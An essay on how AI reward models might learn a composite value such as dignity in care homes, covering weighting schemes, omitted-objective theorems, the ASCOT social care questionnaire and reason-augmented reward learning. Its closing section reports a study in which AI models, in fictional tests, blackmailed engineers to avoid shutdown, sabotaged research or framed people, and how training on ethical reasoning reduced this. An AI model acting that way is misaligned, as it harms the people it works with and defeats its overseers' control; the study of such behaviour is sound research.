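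The advantage of naming the rules is less clear against the stronger single-score models. With equal weights, the rules did about 3 points better on one base model and nearly 2 points worse on the other. The rule-based models also used ratings from a much larger model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of having separate rules.

ENCORE's own contribution is the way it sets the weights. For each rule it calculates the entropy of the ratings, which is high when they are spread evenly over the scale and low when most responses get the same mark. The weight on rule k is

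w(k) = exp(−H(k)/2) / Σ exp(−H(j)/2), summed over every rule j

where H is the entropy. Rules with more scattered ratings thus count for less. Li and colleagues justify this by showing that, among their ten rules, higher entropy went with lower accuracy in predicting people's choices, with correlations between −0.84 and −0.96. They also offer a theorem that high-entropy rules get almost no weight when a model learns the weights by fitting choices.

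The theorem assumes that a high-entropy rule rates good responses no higher than bad ones, but high entropy doesn't imply that. Suppose every pair in the care home's data has one response that gives the resident control and one that doesn't, and nurses always prefer the first. Half of all responses then pass the control rule, which gives it the highest entropy a pass-or-fail rule can have, yet it predicts every choice. If 10% of responses fail the privacy rule, its entropy is about 0.33, compared with 0.69 for control. ENCORE would then give privacy about 20% more weight because it varies less in this dataset, regardless of how much either part matters to a resident. For dignity, it seems safer to fit the weights to overall judgments or take them from a survey, as one social care questionnaire does.

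### What an omitted part costs

Learning weights for the listed parts of a value can't protect a part that is missing from the list. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell model a system whose objective rewards only some of the goods that people want. They assume that each good adds to what people want, that limited resources force trade-offs between the goods, and that the system optimises its objective as far as the resources allow. They prove that each omitted good then ends up at its lowest possible level, because otherwise the system could take resources away from it and use them to increase a rewarded good.

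Suppose ten staff hours are divided among control, privacy and respectful treatment, and each part is worth the square root of the hours spent on it. The total value is highest, at 5.48, when each part gets 3.33 hours. If the designers leave out respectful treatment, the assistant plans the rota to maximise only the other two.

| Hours for control and for privacy | Hours for respectful treatment | Measured score | True total |
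|---|---|---|---|
| 3.33 each | 3.33 | 3.65 | 5.48 |
| 4.5 each | 1 | 4.24 | 5.24 |
| 5 each | 0 | 4.47 | 4.47 |

The measured score rises throughout, from 3.65 to 4.47, while the true total falls from 5.48 to 4.47. Most of that fall comes from the last hour moved away from respectful treatment, which lowers the true total by 0.77, while the first 2.33 hours lower it by only 0.23. A pilot with a weak optimiser could therefore look like a success, because the score would be much better and the loss too small to notice. If the designers had measured control alone, all ten hours would have gone to it and the true total would have been 3.16.

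Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give conditions under which continued optimisation makes people worse off without limit. This can't happen in the care home example, because nobody can spend less than zero hours on respectful treatment.

The theorem also depends on the goods competing for resources, and the parts of dignity compete only partly. Closing a door, for example, takes no staff time. A carer who spends half an hour helping the resident to wash in her own way is probably also treating her respectfully, so respect could rise even if nobody measured it. The risk is greatest for things that take time but don't contribute to any listed part, such as sitting with a resident who is upset after her bath.

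Reserving some of the resources limits the damage. If the assistant could plan only eight of the ten hours and staff spent the other two on whatever it seemed to neglect, the true total would be 5.41. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell similarly consider letting people revise the objective as they see its effects, or having the system leave unmentioned goods as they are. Designers could also look for a missing part by training an unrestricted single-score model on the same judgments. If that model predicts held-out choices much better than the named parts do, either the list is incomplete or a weighted sum is the wrong way to combine the parts.

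### Parts within parts, and parts that overlap

A critic could say that the named parts of dignity can have the same problem as dignity itself. Privacy, for example, is also composite, because it depends on who sees the resident undressed, who hears about her body and who reads her notes. A system that can value dignity for the wrong reason can therefore make the same mistake with privacy.

The philosopher Chang (2025) argues in *Aligning AI with Human Values*, a workshop draft, that AI designers make a basic mistake when they replace a value with something countable, because the stand-in works in some circumstances and fails in others. That objection would apply to stopping the regress at something a machine can count, such as closed doors. She gives the example of an American system meant to find the patients with the greatest health needs. It predicted medical costs instead, and missed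 more than half of the Black patients it should have found, because they tended to receive less care unless they were much sicker.

Designers can stop dividing a value into parts at any level where people's judgments are good enough, even if a machine can't count what they're judging. A nurse can judge which response is more private as directly as she can judge which is more dignified. Designers can also measure whether dividing a part further improves agreement, and there is little reason to do it if it doesn't. For example, nurses who disagree about whether a resident with advanced dementia has dignity might agree almost completely about which response exposes her to fewer people.

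Overall impressions can still affect the answers to narrow questions. A nurse who dislikes a carer's tone may mark the response down on privacy too. To check for this, other nurses could rate the same response with only the tone changed. The privacy marks should stay the same, so a difference would reveal the effect.

Another objection is that overlapping parts count the same thing twice. Knocking on the bathroom door protects the resident's privacy and treats her with respect. Suppose nurses consider knocking as valuable as letting her choose her time. If each part has a weight of 1, knocking earns 2 points, one for privacy and one for respect, while the choice of time earns 1.

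Fitting the weights to overall judgments removes this error. With weights of 0.5 on privacy, 0.5 on respect and 1 on control, knocking and choosing tie, as they should. But weights of 0.9 on privacy and 0.1 on respect would fit just as well, and the difference matters when something provides one without the other. If knocking is valuable only because it prevents exposure, a screen that prevents exposure equally well should earn 1 point. With equal weights it earns 0.5, because it isn't a gesture of respect.

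The same thing happened in a second simulation by Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues, in which drivers crossed a road network based on Shanghai's. Faster roads also used less fuel, so efficiency and sustainability tended to rise together. One simulated driver had weights of 0 on sustainability, 0.33 on comfort and 0.67 on efficiency. The method estimated them as 0.15, 0.41 and 0.45, which wrongly implied that she cared about sustainability. The estimated weights produced essentially the same routes as the true ones, but they predicted only 95% of her preferences between randomly chosen trips. Even with the values named and each scored almost perfectly, the method didn't recover why she chose as she did. As with control and courtesy, it would help to have choices between options that score high on one of the overlapping parts and low on the other.

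### Conflicts that a list doesn't settle

Companies that train language models often name values without giving them numerical weights, in a written list of principles for the model's behaviour called a model specification. *Stress-testing model specs reveals character differences among language models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025), a project led by Anthropic fellows, tested what happens when such principles conflict. The researchers generated more than 300,000 requests that each set two values against each other. One was about whether an internet company should charge poor rural communities less, which sets social equity against business effectiveness. Twelve models from four companies answered, and the researchers scored every answer from 0 (strongly opposing a value) to 6 (strongly favouring it).

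At least two models' answers differed meaningfully in more than 220,000 cases, and in more than 70,000 some answers favoured a value that others opposed. The researchers also checked five OpenAI models against the company's published specification. Cases in which all five broke it were 5 to 13 times as common where the models disagreed strongly. Many of these cases involved principles that contradict each other, such as assuming that users have good intentions and refusing requests that could enable harm. The three language models used to judge whether answers complied with the specification also often disagreed, with an agreement of 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

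These figures don't show how often conflicts arise in ordinary use, because the researchers designed every request to cause one. Zhang and colleagues also note that they relied mainly on Claude models to judge disagreement, and that the twelve models may differ for reasons unrelated to their specifications. The comparison among OpenAI's models is stronger evidence, since all five were meant to follow the same document. It suggests that an assistant given a list of values to respect, such as control, privacy and courtesy, would have to improvise when the resident wants to wash in the evening but the private bathroom is free only in the morning.

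Numerical weights would settle every such conflict, but they might settle some that have no correct answer. Chang calls these hard choices and proposes that AI systems bring in a person to make them, then treat the person's decision as part of how human values develop. In her earlier philosophical work, she argues that two options can be "on a par", meaning that neither is better and yet they aren't equally good. Suppose neither the evening slot in the shared bathroom nor the morning slot in the private one seems better. If they were equally good, adding a warm towel to the evening slot would make it the better option. If the evening slot still doesn't seem better with the towel, the two weren't equally good to begin with.

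No set of scores can represent this pattern, and designers could look for it in the data. Suppose 88% of nurses prefer the evening slot with the towel to the evening slot without it, which implies a score gap of 2 under the Bradley-Terry formula. If nurses split evenly between the plain evening slot and the morning slot, the formula predicts that 88% will also prefer the evening slot with the towel to the morning slot. A result near 55% would mean that no set of scores fits all three comparisons. It wouldn't prove that the options are on a par, because nurses may find it harder to compare options that differ in several ways, or may disagree with one another.

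An assistant can respond sensibly without knowing which explanation is right. Suppose the nurses' choices are consistent with any weight on control from 0.4 to 0.6, with the rest on privacy. The evening slot scores 1 on control and 0 on privacy, and the morning slot scores 0 and 1. The evening slot has the higher total only if the weight on control is above 0.5, so the assistant should tell staff to ask the resident. If a screen in the shared bathroom raised the evening slot's privacy score to 0.6, its total would be 0.76 even at the lowest weight on control, compared with 0.6 for the morning slot, and the assistant could recommend it.

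If the resident can no longer weigh the options, staff have to decide for her. If developers later add that decision to the training data, the model will learn from it as though one answer had been better all along.

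## A worked case from social care: the ASCOT questionnaire

Researchers in England have already put a number on dignity without using AI. They named the parts of a larger good, including dignity, and used people's choices to learn how much each part is worth. Their questionnaire, the Adult Social Care Outcomes Toolkit (ASCOT), measures quality of life for people who need long-term help with things like washing, meals and getting out of the house. In *Outcomes of social care for adults*, Netten, Burge and colleagues (2012) aimed to give social care an equivalent of the measure that health economists use to compare treatments. ASCOT became part of England's annual survey of people who use social care.

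ASCOT divides quality of life into eight domains: control over daily life, personal cleanliness, food and drink, safety, social contact, occupation (having worthwhile things to do), the cleanliness and comfort of the home, and dignity. Each domain has one scored question with four possible answers. The top answer usually describes having things as one wants them, and the second describes having enough. The third describes an unmet need, and the fourth describes a more serious one that could in principle damage the person's health.

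Dignity was a late addition to ASCOT. Netten and colleagues found 15 studies in which the way staff gave care affected people's quality of life, such as whether staff were kind and listened. The team expected the other domains to cover most of this, since an unreliable carer reduces a person's control and an abusive one makes her less safe. They added dignity to cover the remaining effect, which was on a person's self-esteem. *ASCOT–SCT4/INT4*, a list of definitions from PSSRU, the University of Kent unit behind the questionnaire, describes dignity as the effect, good or bad, that care has on someone's sense of self and personal significance. This is close to Killmister's idea of humiliation. It fits Barclay's account less well, because staff can deny someone equal status without making her feel any worse.

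### Turning picks into weights

To find out how much each domain matters, Netten and colleagues showed about 1,000 members of the public descriptions of life with care needs. Each description had eight sentences, one per domain. People picked the best sentence, then the worst of the remaining seven, then the second best and the second worst. Comparing two whole descriptions would have been harder, because people would have had to weigh sixteen sentences at once.

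Eight domains with four levels each allow 65,536 descriptions. The researchers used 32, chosen so that the domains varied independently. A respondent could therefore read about someone who had all the control she wanted but whose carers completely undermined how she felt about herself. By contrast, control and courtesy always varied together in the care home that took its examples from its best and worst carers.

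A choice model then turned the picks into values. If V(i) is the value of sentence i, the probability that a person picks it as the best is

P(i) = exp(V(i)) / Σ exp(V(j)), summed over every sentence j still available

When only two sentences are left, the model reduces to the Bradley-Terry formula. For worst picks, the model reverses the signs of the values. In the UK results, having as much control as one wants has a value of 5.86, and being helped in a way that doesn't affect how one feels about oneself has a value of 3.73. If only those two sentences were left, the model would predict that people pick the first as better about 89% of the time, before adjustments for factors such as a sentence's position in the list.

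Netten and colleagues rescaled the values so that the best answer on control has a weight of 1 and the worst has a weight of 0. As with a reward model's scores, the zero point is arbitrary, so we can use the weights to rank lives but not to measure how good a life is compared with being dead. Economists need that measure to compare care with treatments that extend life.

A second task, called time trade-off, supplied that. A smaller group of 126 people imagined living for ten years in a described state and said how many years in the ideal state would be equally good. Someone who would accept six ideal years in exchange for the ten gives the state a score of 0.6. Being dead scores 0, and states that people consider worse than being dead get negative scores. After excluding nine people, for reasons such as rushing or giving the worst state the highest score, the researchers averaged the answers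 for 64 states and fitted a straight line:

score = 0.203 × (sum of the eight weights) − 0.466

The ideal state scores 1, and the state with the worst answer in every domain scores −0.171.

### One person's score in two countries

In *Development of Japanese utility weights for the Adult Social Care Outcomes Toolkit*, Shiroiwa, Moriyama and colleagues (2019) gave both tasks to 1,050 people in five Japanese cities. The table compares the two countries' weights for control and dignity.

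| Answer | UK weight | Japanese weight |
|---|---|---|
| **Control over daily life** | | |
| As much as I want | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Adequate | 0.919 | 0.954 |
| Some, but not enough | 0.541 | 0.089 |
| None | 0 | 0 |
| **Dignity: how I'm helped and treated** | | |
| Makes me feel better about myself | 0.847 | 0.704 |
| Doesn't affect how I feel about myself | 0.637 | 0.347 |
| Sometimes undermines how I feel about myself | 0.295 | 0.059 |
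| Completely undermines how I feel about myself | 0.263 | 0.000 |

Netten and colleagues work through an example of a person who eats well and has enough to do, but feels unsafe and isolated, has too little control, and sometimes feels undermined by the way others help. The next table shows the scores for these answers under both sets of weights.

| Domain | Answer | UK weight | Japanese weight |
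|---|---|---|---|
| Home | Adequately clean and comfortable | 0.780 | 0.825 |
| Safety | Less than adequate | 0.298 | 0.156 |
| Food and drink | All I like, when I want | 0.879 | 0.875 |
| Personal cleanliness | Adequate | 0.789 | 0.686 |
| Control | Some, but not enough | 0.541 | 0.089 |
| Social contact | Little, and feels isolated | 0.241 | 0.033 |
| Dignity | Sometimes undermined | 0.295 | 0.059 |
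| Occupation | Enough of what I value | 0.927 | 0.975 |
| **Sum** | | **4.750** | **3.698** |

The UK formula gives this person 0.498. Netten and colleagues print 0.500 because their sum includes 0.798 for personal cleanliness instead of the 0.789 in their list of weights. If the carers changed their manner so that she felt better about herself, and nothing else changed, her score would rise to 0.610. Ten years of that improvement would be worth a little over one extra year of ideal life by the public's valuation.

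Japan has its own formula, 0.221 × the sum − 0.496, which gives the same person only 0.321. The answer on control accounts for 0.45 of the 1.05 difference between the two sums. Shiroiwa and colleagues suggest that the Japanese ideal of a long, active life followed by a quick death might explain why people there so strongly dislike having only some control. This is speculative, and they warn that translation can affect weights, so a Japanese sentence slightly harsher than "some control, but not enough" could produce the same result.

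Hajji, Trukeschitz and colleagues (2020), in *Population-based preference weights for the Adult Social Care Outcomes Toolkit (ASCOT)*, ran the picking task online with 1,000 Austrian adults. Respondents least liked the answers describing high needs in dignity and in social contact. In Japan, the worst answer on dignity tied with the worst answer on control for last place. In the UK, only an unclean home seemed less bad than the worst answer on dignity, out of the eight worst answers. The surveys differed in language and date, and the Austrian one was online, so the differences between countries may not be purely cultural. Even so, a designer who took dignity's weight from one country's choices would have little reason to trust it in another.

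### What a single question on dignity leaves out

Before the surveys, Netten and colleagues tested the wording in interviews with 30 people who used care services. Some felt bad about themselves because they found it hard to accept needing help, rather than because of anything their carers did. Some of these people answered that the way they were treated didn't affect how they felt, while others said it undermined them. The second answer could therefore mean that the carers were rude or that the person hated being dependent.

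ASCOT now first asks how having help at all makes the person feel, and doesn't score the answer. Shiroiwa and colleagues explain that this question lets people say they dislike needing help, so that they can answer the scored question only about how they are treated. Without it, a well-treated person who dislikes needing help might choose "sometimes undermines" instead of "doesn't affect", which would lower her score by about 0.07 and make her carers look responsible. The interviewers found the problem by asking people to explain their answers. More tick-box questionnaires would probably not have revealed it.

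Leaving the extra question unscored is also a decision about what dignity is. On Killmister's account, a woman whose principles include looking after herself may lose some dignity whenever someone else washes her, however kindly. A shower seat that let her wash alone could restore it, but ASCOT would record the benefit as a gain in control, if at all. People may also link the two questions. Among 458 service users who did the picking task, those who said that having help didn't make them feel worse about themselves gave dignity slightly less weight than the others.

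The extra question keeps one unwanted reason from affecting the dignity answer but doesn't identify the reasons that remain. Suppose one woman feels undermined because her carer leaves the bathroom door open, and another because hers calls her "sweetie". Both choose the same answer and lose the same number of points, so the agency can't tell from their scores whether its carers need to close doors or change how they speak to people. ASCOT divides quality of life into parts, but it treats dignity as a single self-reported part. Privacy has no domain of its own, so it affects the score mainly through how exposure makes someone feel.

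The top answer on dignity also differs from the top answers to the other questions. A woman who wants little company can still give the top answer on social contact, that she has as much as she wants. But a self-assured woman with excellent carers may truthfully give the second answer on dignity, that the way they treat her doesn't affect how she feels about herself. Her score is then 0.04 lower than that of someone whose carers boost her self-esteem. *An assessment of the construct validity of the ASCOT measure* (Malley, Towers et al., 2012) reports that people who chose this second answer in test interviews generally needed less help. For some of them, it may mean only that care plays a small part in their lives.

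In ASCOT, the person describes her own life and the public's weights determine how her answers are scored. Van Loon, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2017), in *Quality of life in a broader perspective*, see this as one safeguard against adaptive preferences, because the people who set the weights haven't had to get used to poor care. They accept that the safeguard is incomplete. If a woman has become so used to rough handling that she says it doesn't affect her, the public's weights are applied to the wrong answer and her score goes up. Netten and colleagues also had to leave out most people with cognitive impairments, because the tasks were too demanding, so the results are weak evidence of what those people would choose.

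### Whether dignity repeats control

Suppose an agency stops asking a woman when she would like to wash. Her answer on control might fall from "adequate" to "some, but not enough", which would lower her score by 0.077 on the UK formula. If this also makes her feel worse about herself, her answer on dignity might fall from "doesn't affect" to "sometimes undermines", which would lower her score by another 0.069. This is double counting only if both answers reflect the same harm, and losing a choice could be a separate harm from feeling belittled by the loss.

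Netten and colleagues dropped a ninth domain, living in one's own home, because it overlapped with others. When asked to imagine living elsewhere, people described a care home in terms of less control and different social contact, which the questionnaire already covered. Researchers could test whether dignity overlaps with other domains by asking people why they chose their answers. If nearly everyone who felt undermined talked about not having a say, the case for a separate dignity domain would be weak.

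Malley and colleagues interviewed 301 older people who received care at home and compared their ASCOT answers with a separate scale of control and autonomy. People with as much control as they wanted averaged 12.0 on that scale, and people with no control averaged 6.4. When people were grouped by their answers to the dignity question, the averages on the same scale varied much less, from 10.4 for those whose treatment didn't affect how they felt to 8.3 for those it undermined. The dignity question therefore seems to measure something other than control.

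It's less clear what the dignity question measures. Of the questions about the quality of care, dignity was most strongly related to whether carers did the things the person wanted done, which sounds like control. Dignity had no detectable relationship with how well people said their carers treated them overall. Malley and colleagues doubt that the overall treatment question is a good one, and people had answered it about six months earlier. Even so, they count dignity among the two domains with the weakest evidence that the question measures what it should.

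Dignity may also have meant something different in the valuation task than it does to people receiving care. A member of the public who reads that someone has all the control she wants but feels completely undermined has to imagine a harm other than being overruled, such as contempt. But a woman receiving care may be thinking of being overruled when she answers the questionnaire. Her score would then be calculated with the weight the public gave to a different harm.

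### A clean house and a contemptuous carer

Because ASCOT adds its weights together, a gain in comfort can offset a loss of dignity. Suppose a woman's home is not quite clean enough and her carer's manner doesn't affect how she feels about herself. A new carer gets the home as clean as she wants but treats her with such contempt that she feels completely undermined. On the UK weights, the cleaner home adds 0.489 and the loss of dignity subtracts 0.374, so her overall score rises by 0.023. On the Japanese weights it rises by 0.085, because people in Japan also put a high value on getting from a slightly unclean home to a very clean one.

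People in the picking task chose the best and worst sentences within one life, and were never asked whether they would accept this exchange. The model relies on the assumption that each sentence adds the same amount regardless of the others. Hajji and colleagues acknowledge that the design requires this strict additivity between the domains.

The time trade-off task did ask about whole lives, and the average answers followed the sums fairly closely, which is evidence that adding works as an approximation. But the fit is too loose to settle the case of the contemptuous carer. The UK formula missed the average answer for a state by 0.091 on average, while the whole drop from "doesn't affect" to "completely undermines" is worth only 0.076. Some of that error must be due to chance, since each state had only about 15 answers. Still, if people think complete humiliation spoils an otherwise comfortable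 life, the UK data could easily fail to show it.

The Japanese data, which have about 124 answers per state, would allow a better test. Researchers could check whether lives with the worst dignity answer score lower than the formula predicts, especially when the other answers are good. If they do, ASCOT needs an interaction term or a threshold.

A council that already objects to the exchange could report the dignity answers separately and investigate any service whose users say it completely undermines them. In the UK study, 22 of the 458 service users said this about the way others helped and treated them, and another 91 said it sometimes undermined them.

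## Training on the reasons as well as the choices

The ASCOT interviewers asked people to explain their answers and discovered that the same answer could mean two things. The care home's designers could also ask nurses for explanations. After choosing between two responses to the refused bath, a nurse would add a rationale, or stated reason for the choice, such as "because she decides when to wash". When control and courtesy always occur together, more choices of the same kind can't show which one the nurse cares about, but a one-sentence rationale might. How much it helps depends on whether it is true and how training uses it.

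### What a bare preference leaves out

A preference only ranks two options. It can mean that someone tends to choose A over B, that she likes A more, or that she judges A better all things considered. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, call preference a thin concept because it conveys nothing beyond "better". They argue that people construct preferences from their reasons and values. A system that ignores those reasons is therefore unlikely to extend the preferences to new options in ways people would endorse.

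Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose modelling a decision in three stages. A nurse first evaluates each response for privacy, control and so on. She then weighs these evaluations in the context of the case, perhaps leaving some options unranked. Finally, she chooses. An ordinary reward model is trained only on the choice. A learner could try to infer the earlier stages from it, but they suspect that decisions alone carry too little information about the concepts people use. They suggest getting approximate meanings from language models, which have learned how people use words like "helpful", and building those meanings into a more structured model of human decisions.

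Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, add that a ranking cannot express "because", "as part of" or "in order to". One nurse may knock to give the resident time to cover herself, and another because that is how people acknowledge that a room belongs to someone else. If both always prefer the carer who knocks, their rankings are identical. Edelman and colleagues make a similar point about bowing, which in some settings is itself the act of showing respect. A preference model has to treat bowing either as something people happen to like or as a means to some other benefit.

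They are equally critical of writing values down as plain text. Suppose a developer instructs an assistant to "be helpful", and a student asks it for the answers to a take-home exam. The instruction doesn't specify whether the assistant should help the student pass, by supplying the answers, or learn, by refusing. Adding another instruction may unpredictably change the assistant's behaviour elsewhere. The instruction "respect the resident's dignity" has the same weakness.

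Their alternative is a family of approaches they call thick models of value, which restrict what can count as a value and represent how values relate, without deciding which values people should hold. In one existing example, a language model interviews people about what they would pay attention to in a difficult choice, such as how ChatGPT should help a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. It looks for criteria such as whether a reply is supportive, and filters out slogans like "pro-life" and "pro-choice". A nurse interviewed about baths might say that she watches for whether the resident can still change her mind once she has undressed. This criterion is more specific than "control" and applies to situations that no training pair covers.

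A thick model could also record how one value resolves a conflict between others. If honesty conflicts with tact, for instance, respect for the listener may explain when each should take priority. But Edelman and colleagues describe the approach as still mostly theoretical, with few implementations. They give good reasons to want such a model but little evidence that it would predict people's judgments about new cases better than a reward model does.

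### Predicting values from other values

People care about far more outcomes than they ever get to choose between. The philosopher de Font-Reaulx (2025) calls this the value generalization problem in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*. He has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but he is confident that the cousin doesn't want a scorpion in his bedroom. He infers this from other things the cousin presumably values, such as his health, without having seen how the cousin treats scorpions.

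De Font-Reaulx concludes that human values have a structure that makes unseen values predictable. A person who wants to avoid flu, and who believes that vaccination prevents it, will value being vaccinated. Vaccination inherits its value from the difference she expects it to make. In general, the value of an outcome o is

V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, x), summed over every outcome x that o affects

Here r(o) is the value o has in itself. The impact on x is the expected value from x if o happens, minus the expected value from x if o doesn't happen.

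To apply the formula to the bathroom door, suppose that humiliation and panic each have a value of −10, and that doors and screens have no value in themselves. If closing the door lowers the chance of humiliation from 40% to 5%, closing it is worth −0.5 − (−4) = 3.5.

| Measure | Chance of humiliation | Chance of panic | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed door, for a resident who minds being seen | 40% → 5% | 0% → 0% | 3.5 |
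| Closed door, for a resident who minds being seen and panics in closed rooms | 40% → 5% | 0% → 60% | −2.5 |
| Screen across an open doorway, for the same resident | 40% → 5% | 0% → 0% | 3.5 |
| Closed door, for a resident who wants company and doesn't mind being seen | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0 |

A system that reasoned like this could score the screen correctly even if no nurse had compared a screen with a door. It would also give the lonely resident's closed door no credit for privacy. An ordinary reward model that had learned "closed doors are good" could get three of the four rows right only by luck.

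The numbers are hard to get because different values can still lead to the same action. A carer who shuts the door may want to protect the resident from being seen or may only want to keep the room warm. Inferring one value from another also requires knowing what the person believes. De Font-Reaulx gives the example of someone who values smoking because he falsely thinks it is nearly harmless, and leaves open whether an AI system should help him smoke.

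Dignity raises another problem. De Font-Reaulx's examples are about means and ends, such as getting vaccinated to avoid flu, but on a composite account privacy is part of dignity rather than a cause of it. The formula can be extended to cover this. If dignity needs both control and privacy, and having both is worth 1, then adding control is worth the probability that privacy is present, such as 0.5 if half the bathrooms have locks. But somebody has to supply the rule that dignity needs both, which is what the designers were trying to learn.

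### Whether reasons are anything more than data

A defender of preference data could accept most of this and still argue that a reason only summarizes many possible choices, so enough choices would make it unnecessary. If a nurse says she chose a response "because [the resident] decides when to wash", this implies that she would also choose a brusque carer over a charming one if only the brusque one gave the resident control. The designers could ask her to make that choice instead of asking for an explanation.

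Edelman and colleagues partly concede the point when they say that preferences can't encode justifications "without impractically large state spaces". The dispute is therefore largely about practicality, where reasons may have a big advantage. Edelman and colleagues observe that designers need some understanding of a value before they know which trade-offs to ask about. A rationale can give designers a hypothesis they lacked. If several nurses wrote "because she got her own clothes back", the designers would know to construct pairs that differ only in clothes.

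A more serious objection is that stated reasons may be rationalisations. Suppose a nurse prefers one carer because his notes are neater, but sincerely writes that he was "more respectful". Training on both her choice and her stated reason could teach a model that neat notes are respectful, which is worse than learning nothing about why she chose.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that some psychological theories deny that reasons usually cause people's actions. They reply that reasons can still justify actions, and that an AI system meant to act on justified grounds can learn from them. This is a fair reply when the stated reason is better than the real one. Respect is a better guide to care than neat notes, even if neat notes were what moved the nurse. But in that case her rationale is evidence of a standard she endorses, not of why she chose as she did, so the designers shouldn't assume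 that it explains her choice.

The designers can check the nurse's stated reason by showing her both carers' notes in the same format. If her preference disappears, respect probably wasn't why she chose. The designers could then keep her rationale as a statement of what matters and discard the choice. Checking every pair would take a lot of work, but a sample would show how often nurses' reasons predict what they do next.

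### Turning a reason into a direction

*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* introduces ReCouPLe, a method that trains a reward model to account for each choice using the reason given for it. A language model converts the task description into a list of numbers, θ, and the reason into another list, ψ. A separate network, the only part changed by training, converts each option into a list of the same length, φ. The option's score is φ · θ, the sum of the products of corresponding numbers in the two lists.

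Each list also defines a direction in space. ReCouPLe splits φ into a component along the rationale's direction and a remainder at right angles to it:

along = ((φ · ψ) / (ψ · ψ)) × ψ

remainder = φ − along

Multiplying each component by θ gives two partial scores that add up to the full score. Ordinary training requires only that the full score predict the choice. ReCouPLe puts the score along the rationale into the Bradley-Terry formula by itself, so that score has to predict the choice too. A strict version also penalises any difference between the two options' remainders. A looser version favours a larger difference along the rationale than in the remainders. Both versions limit how much of the total score can come from the rationale, so that the model doesn't discard everything else.

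Suppose φ has only two numbers, one for control and one for courtesy, and the task description weights them equally, so θ is (1, 1). The network represents the evening visit as (0.5, 1.5) and the rota bath as (0, 0). Their scores differ by 2, so the model already gives the nurse's choice a probability of 88%, and ordinary training would change it little. But three quarters of that difference comes from courtesy. If the nurse's rationale is about control, ψ is (1, 0), and only 0.5 of the difference counts. The probability falls to 62%, and the strict version adds a penalty for the remaining 1.5. Training can raise this probability and reduce the penalty by making the network represent the two responses as more different in control and more similar in courtesy.

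The researchers tested ReCouPLe on simulated robots. In one experiment, a robot arm had to handle the larger of two cubes. During training, the larger cube was always red in the picking task and always blue in the placing task. The researchers then swapped the colours and measured how often each reward model still preferred the larger cube. Before the swap, every reward model was right at least 94% of the time.

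| Training method | Picking, colours swapped | Placing, colours swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Choices only, each task separately | 54.0% | 83.0% |
| Choices only, both tasks together | 60.0% | 82.0% |
| Choices plus a separate score for the rationale | 62.0% | 80.0% |
| ReCouPLe, strict version | 82.0% | 94.0% |
| ReCouPLe, looser version | 63.3% | 80.7% |

The method in the third row used the same rationales as ReCouPLe but gained almost nothing from them, so adding reasons to the data is not enough if the model can still fit the choices some other way. With camera images instead of a list of each cube's properties, the model trained on separate choices was right only 17% of the time on picking. That is far below the 50% expected from guessing, so it was clearly following colour. The strict version was right 71% of the time. Its advantage was less consistent when the researchers trained on four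 tasks together. On pulling the larger cube, one of the four, it was right 86% of the time, compared with 91% for the model trained only on choices.

The researchers also tested whether reasons learned in some tasks would help in another. They trained reward models on pushing a puck, pushing it past a wall, and picking it up and placing it past a wall, then tested them on picking and placing with no wall. Accuracy was 54.7% with choices only, 66.3% with the strict version and 62.7% with the looser one. The gain is modest, and with 100 test pairs, each figure could easily be off by 5 points. If the gain carried over to care homes, a rationale like "she decides" might help a model apply what it learned about baths to meals.

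Software produced all the rationales in these experiments, and each one named something that really counted. Nurses' rationales would be messier. In the cube tasks, the rationale was always that the cube was larger. In the puck tasks, the software had access to the true reward and all its components. It sampled a reason from a set of prepared phrases, favouring components on which the winning option did better. For example, if the winner was 2 points better on grip and 1 point better on closeness to the goal, the software would cite grip about 73% of the time.

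Some follow-up tests are more encouraging. Replacing the single cube phrase with 16 paraphrases raised the strict version's accuracy on swapped picking from 82% to 87%. Accuracy was still 78% when only a quarter of the pairs had rationales, so nurses might not have to explain every choice. But the researchers didn't test false rationales, and they acknowledge that real ones may be noisy or expensive to collect. A simple next experiment would attach "the cube is red" to a fifth of the pairs and measure how much accuracy falls.

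Dignity also differs from the cube task because a nurse who names control in one case may still think courtesy matters, whereas colour was irrelevant to the cubes. The strict version would push the model to treat the two responses as equal in everything she didn't mention. The researchers recommend the looser version when many different reasons explain people's choices, though it did poorly with the cubes, where there was only one reason. In another test, with four or five reasons per task and a misleading background colour, the looser version reached 79% and 90% on two tasks, compared with 71% and 76% for the strict version and at most 37% and 23% for models trained only on choices. This test is the closest of the experiments to a composite good, although the background colour was still something the model should ignore entirely.

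The method also works only if the rationale and the task description point in related directions. If they are at right angles, the score along the rationale is always zero. Some overlap was likely in the cube task, because its description already mentioned the larger cube. But a language model's direction for "there was a screen across the doorway" may not overlap much with its direction for "respects the resident's dignity".

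### Giving the assistant reasons to imitate

Rationales can also go into the assistant's own training examples. In the care home, the assistant would learn from responses that recommend coming back in the evening and explain why the resident's refusal matters. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tested this approach at Anthropic on a different problem. Earlier tests had found that AI models sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. The researchers measured how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in three kinds of scenario, where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

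Researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 examples of an assistant behaving correctly in similar dilemmas, which reduced the misalignment rate from 22% to 15%. They then generated new examples with extra instructions that encouraged the assistant to think about ethics, and removed the instructions before training. The assistant behaved correctly in both sets, but in the second it more often discussed its values and explained its decision. Training on the best version of these examples reduced the rate to about 3%.

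| Training examples | Amount of text (tokens) | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|---|
| No additional examples | – | 22% |
| Correct behaviour in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| Correct behaviour with ethical reasoning | About 30 million | About 3% |
| The same, with more examples | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |
| The same advice without the final rewriting | About 3 million | 19% |

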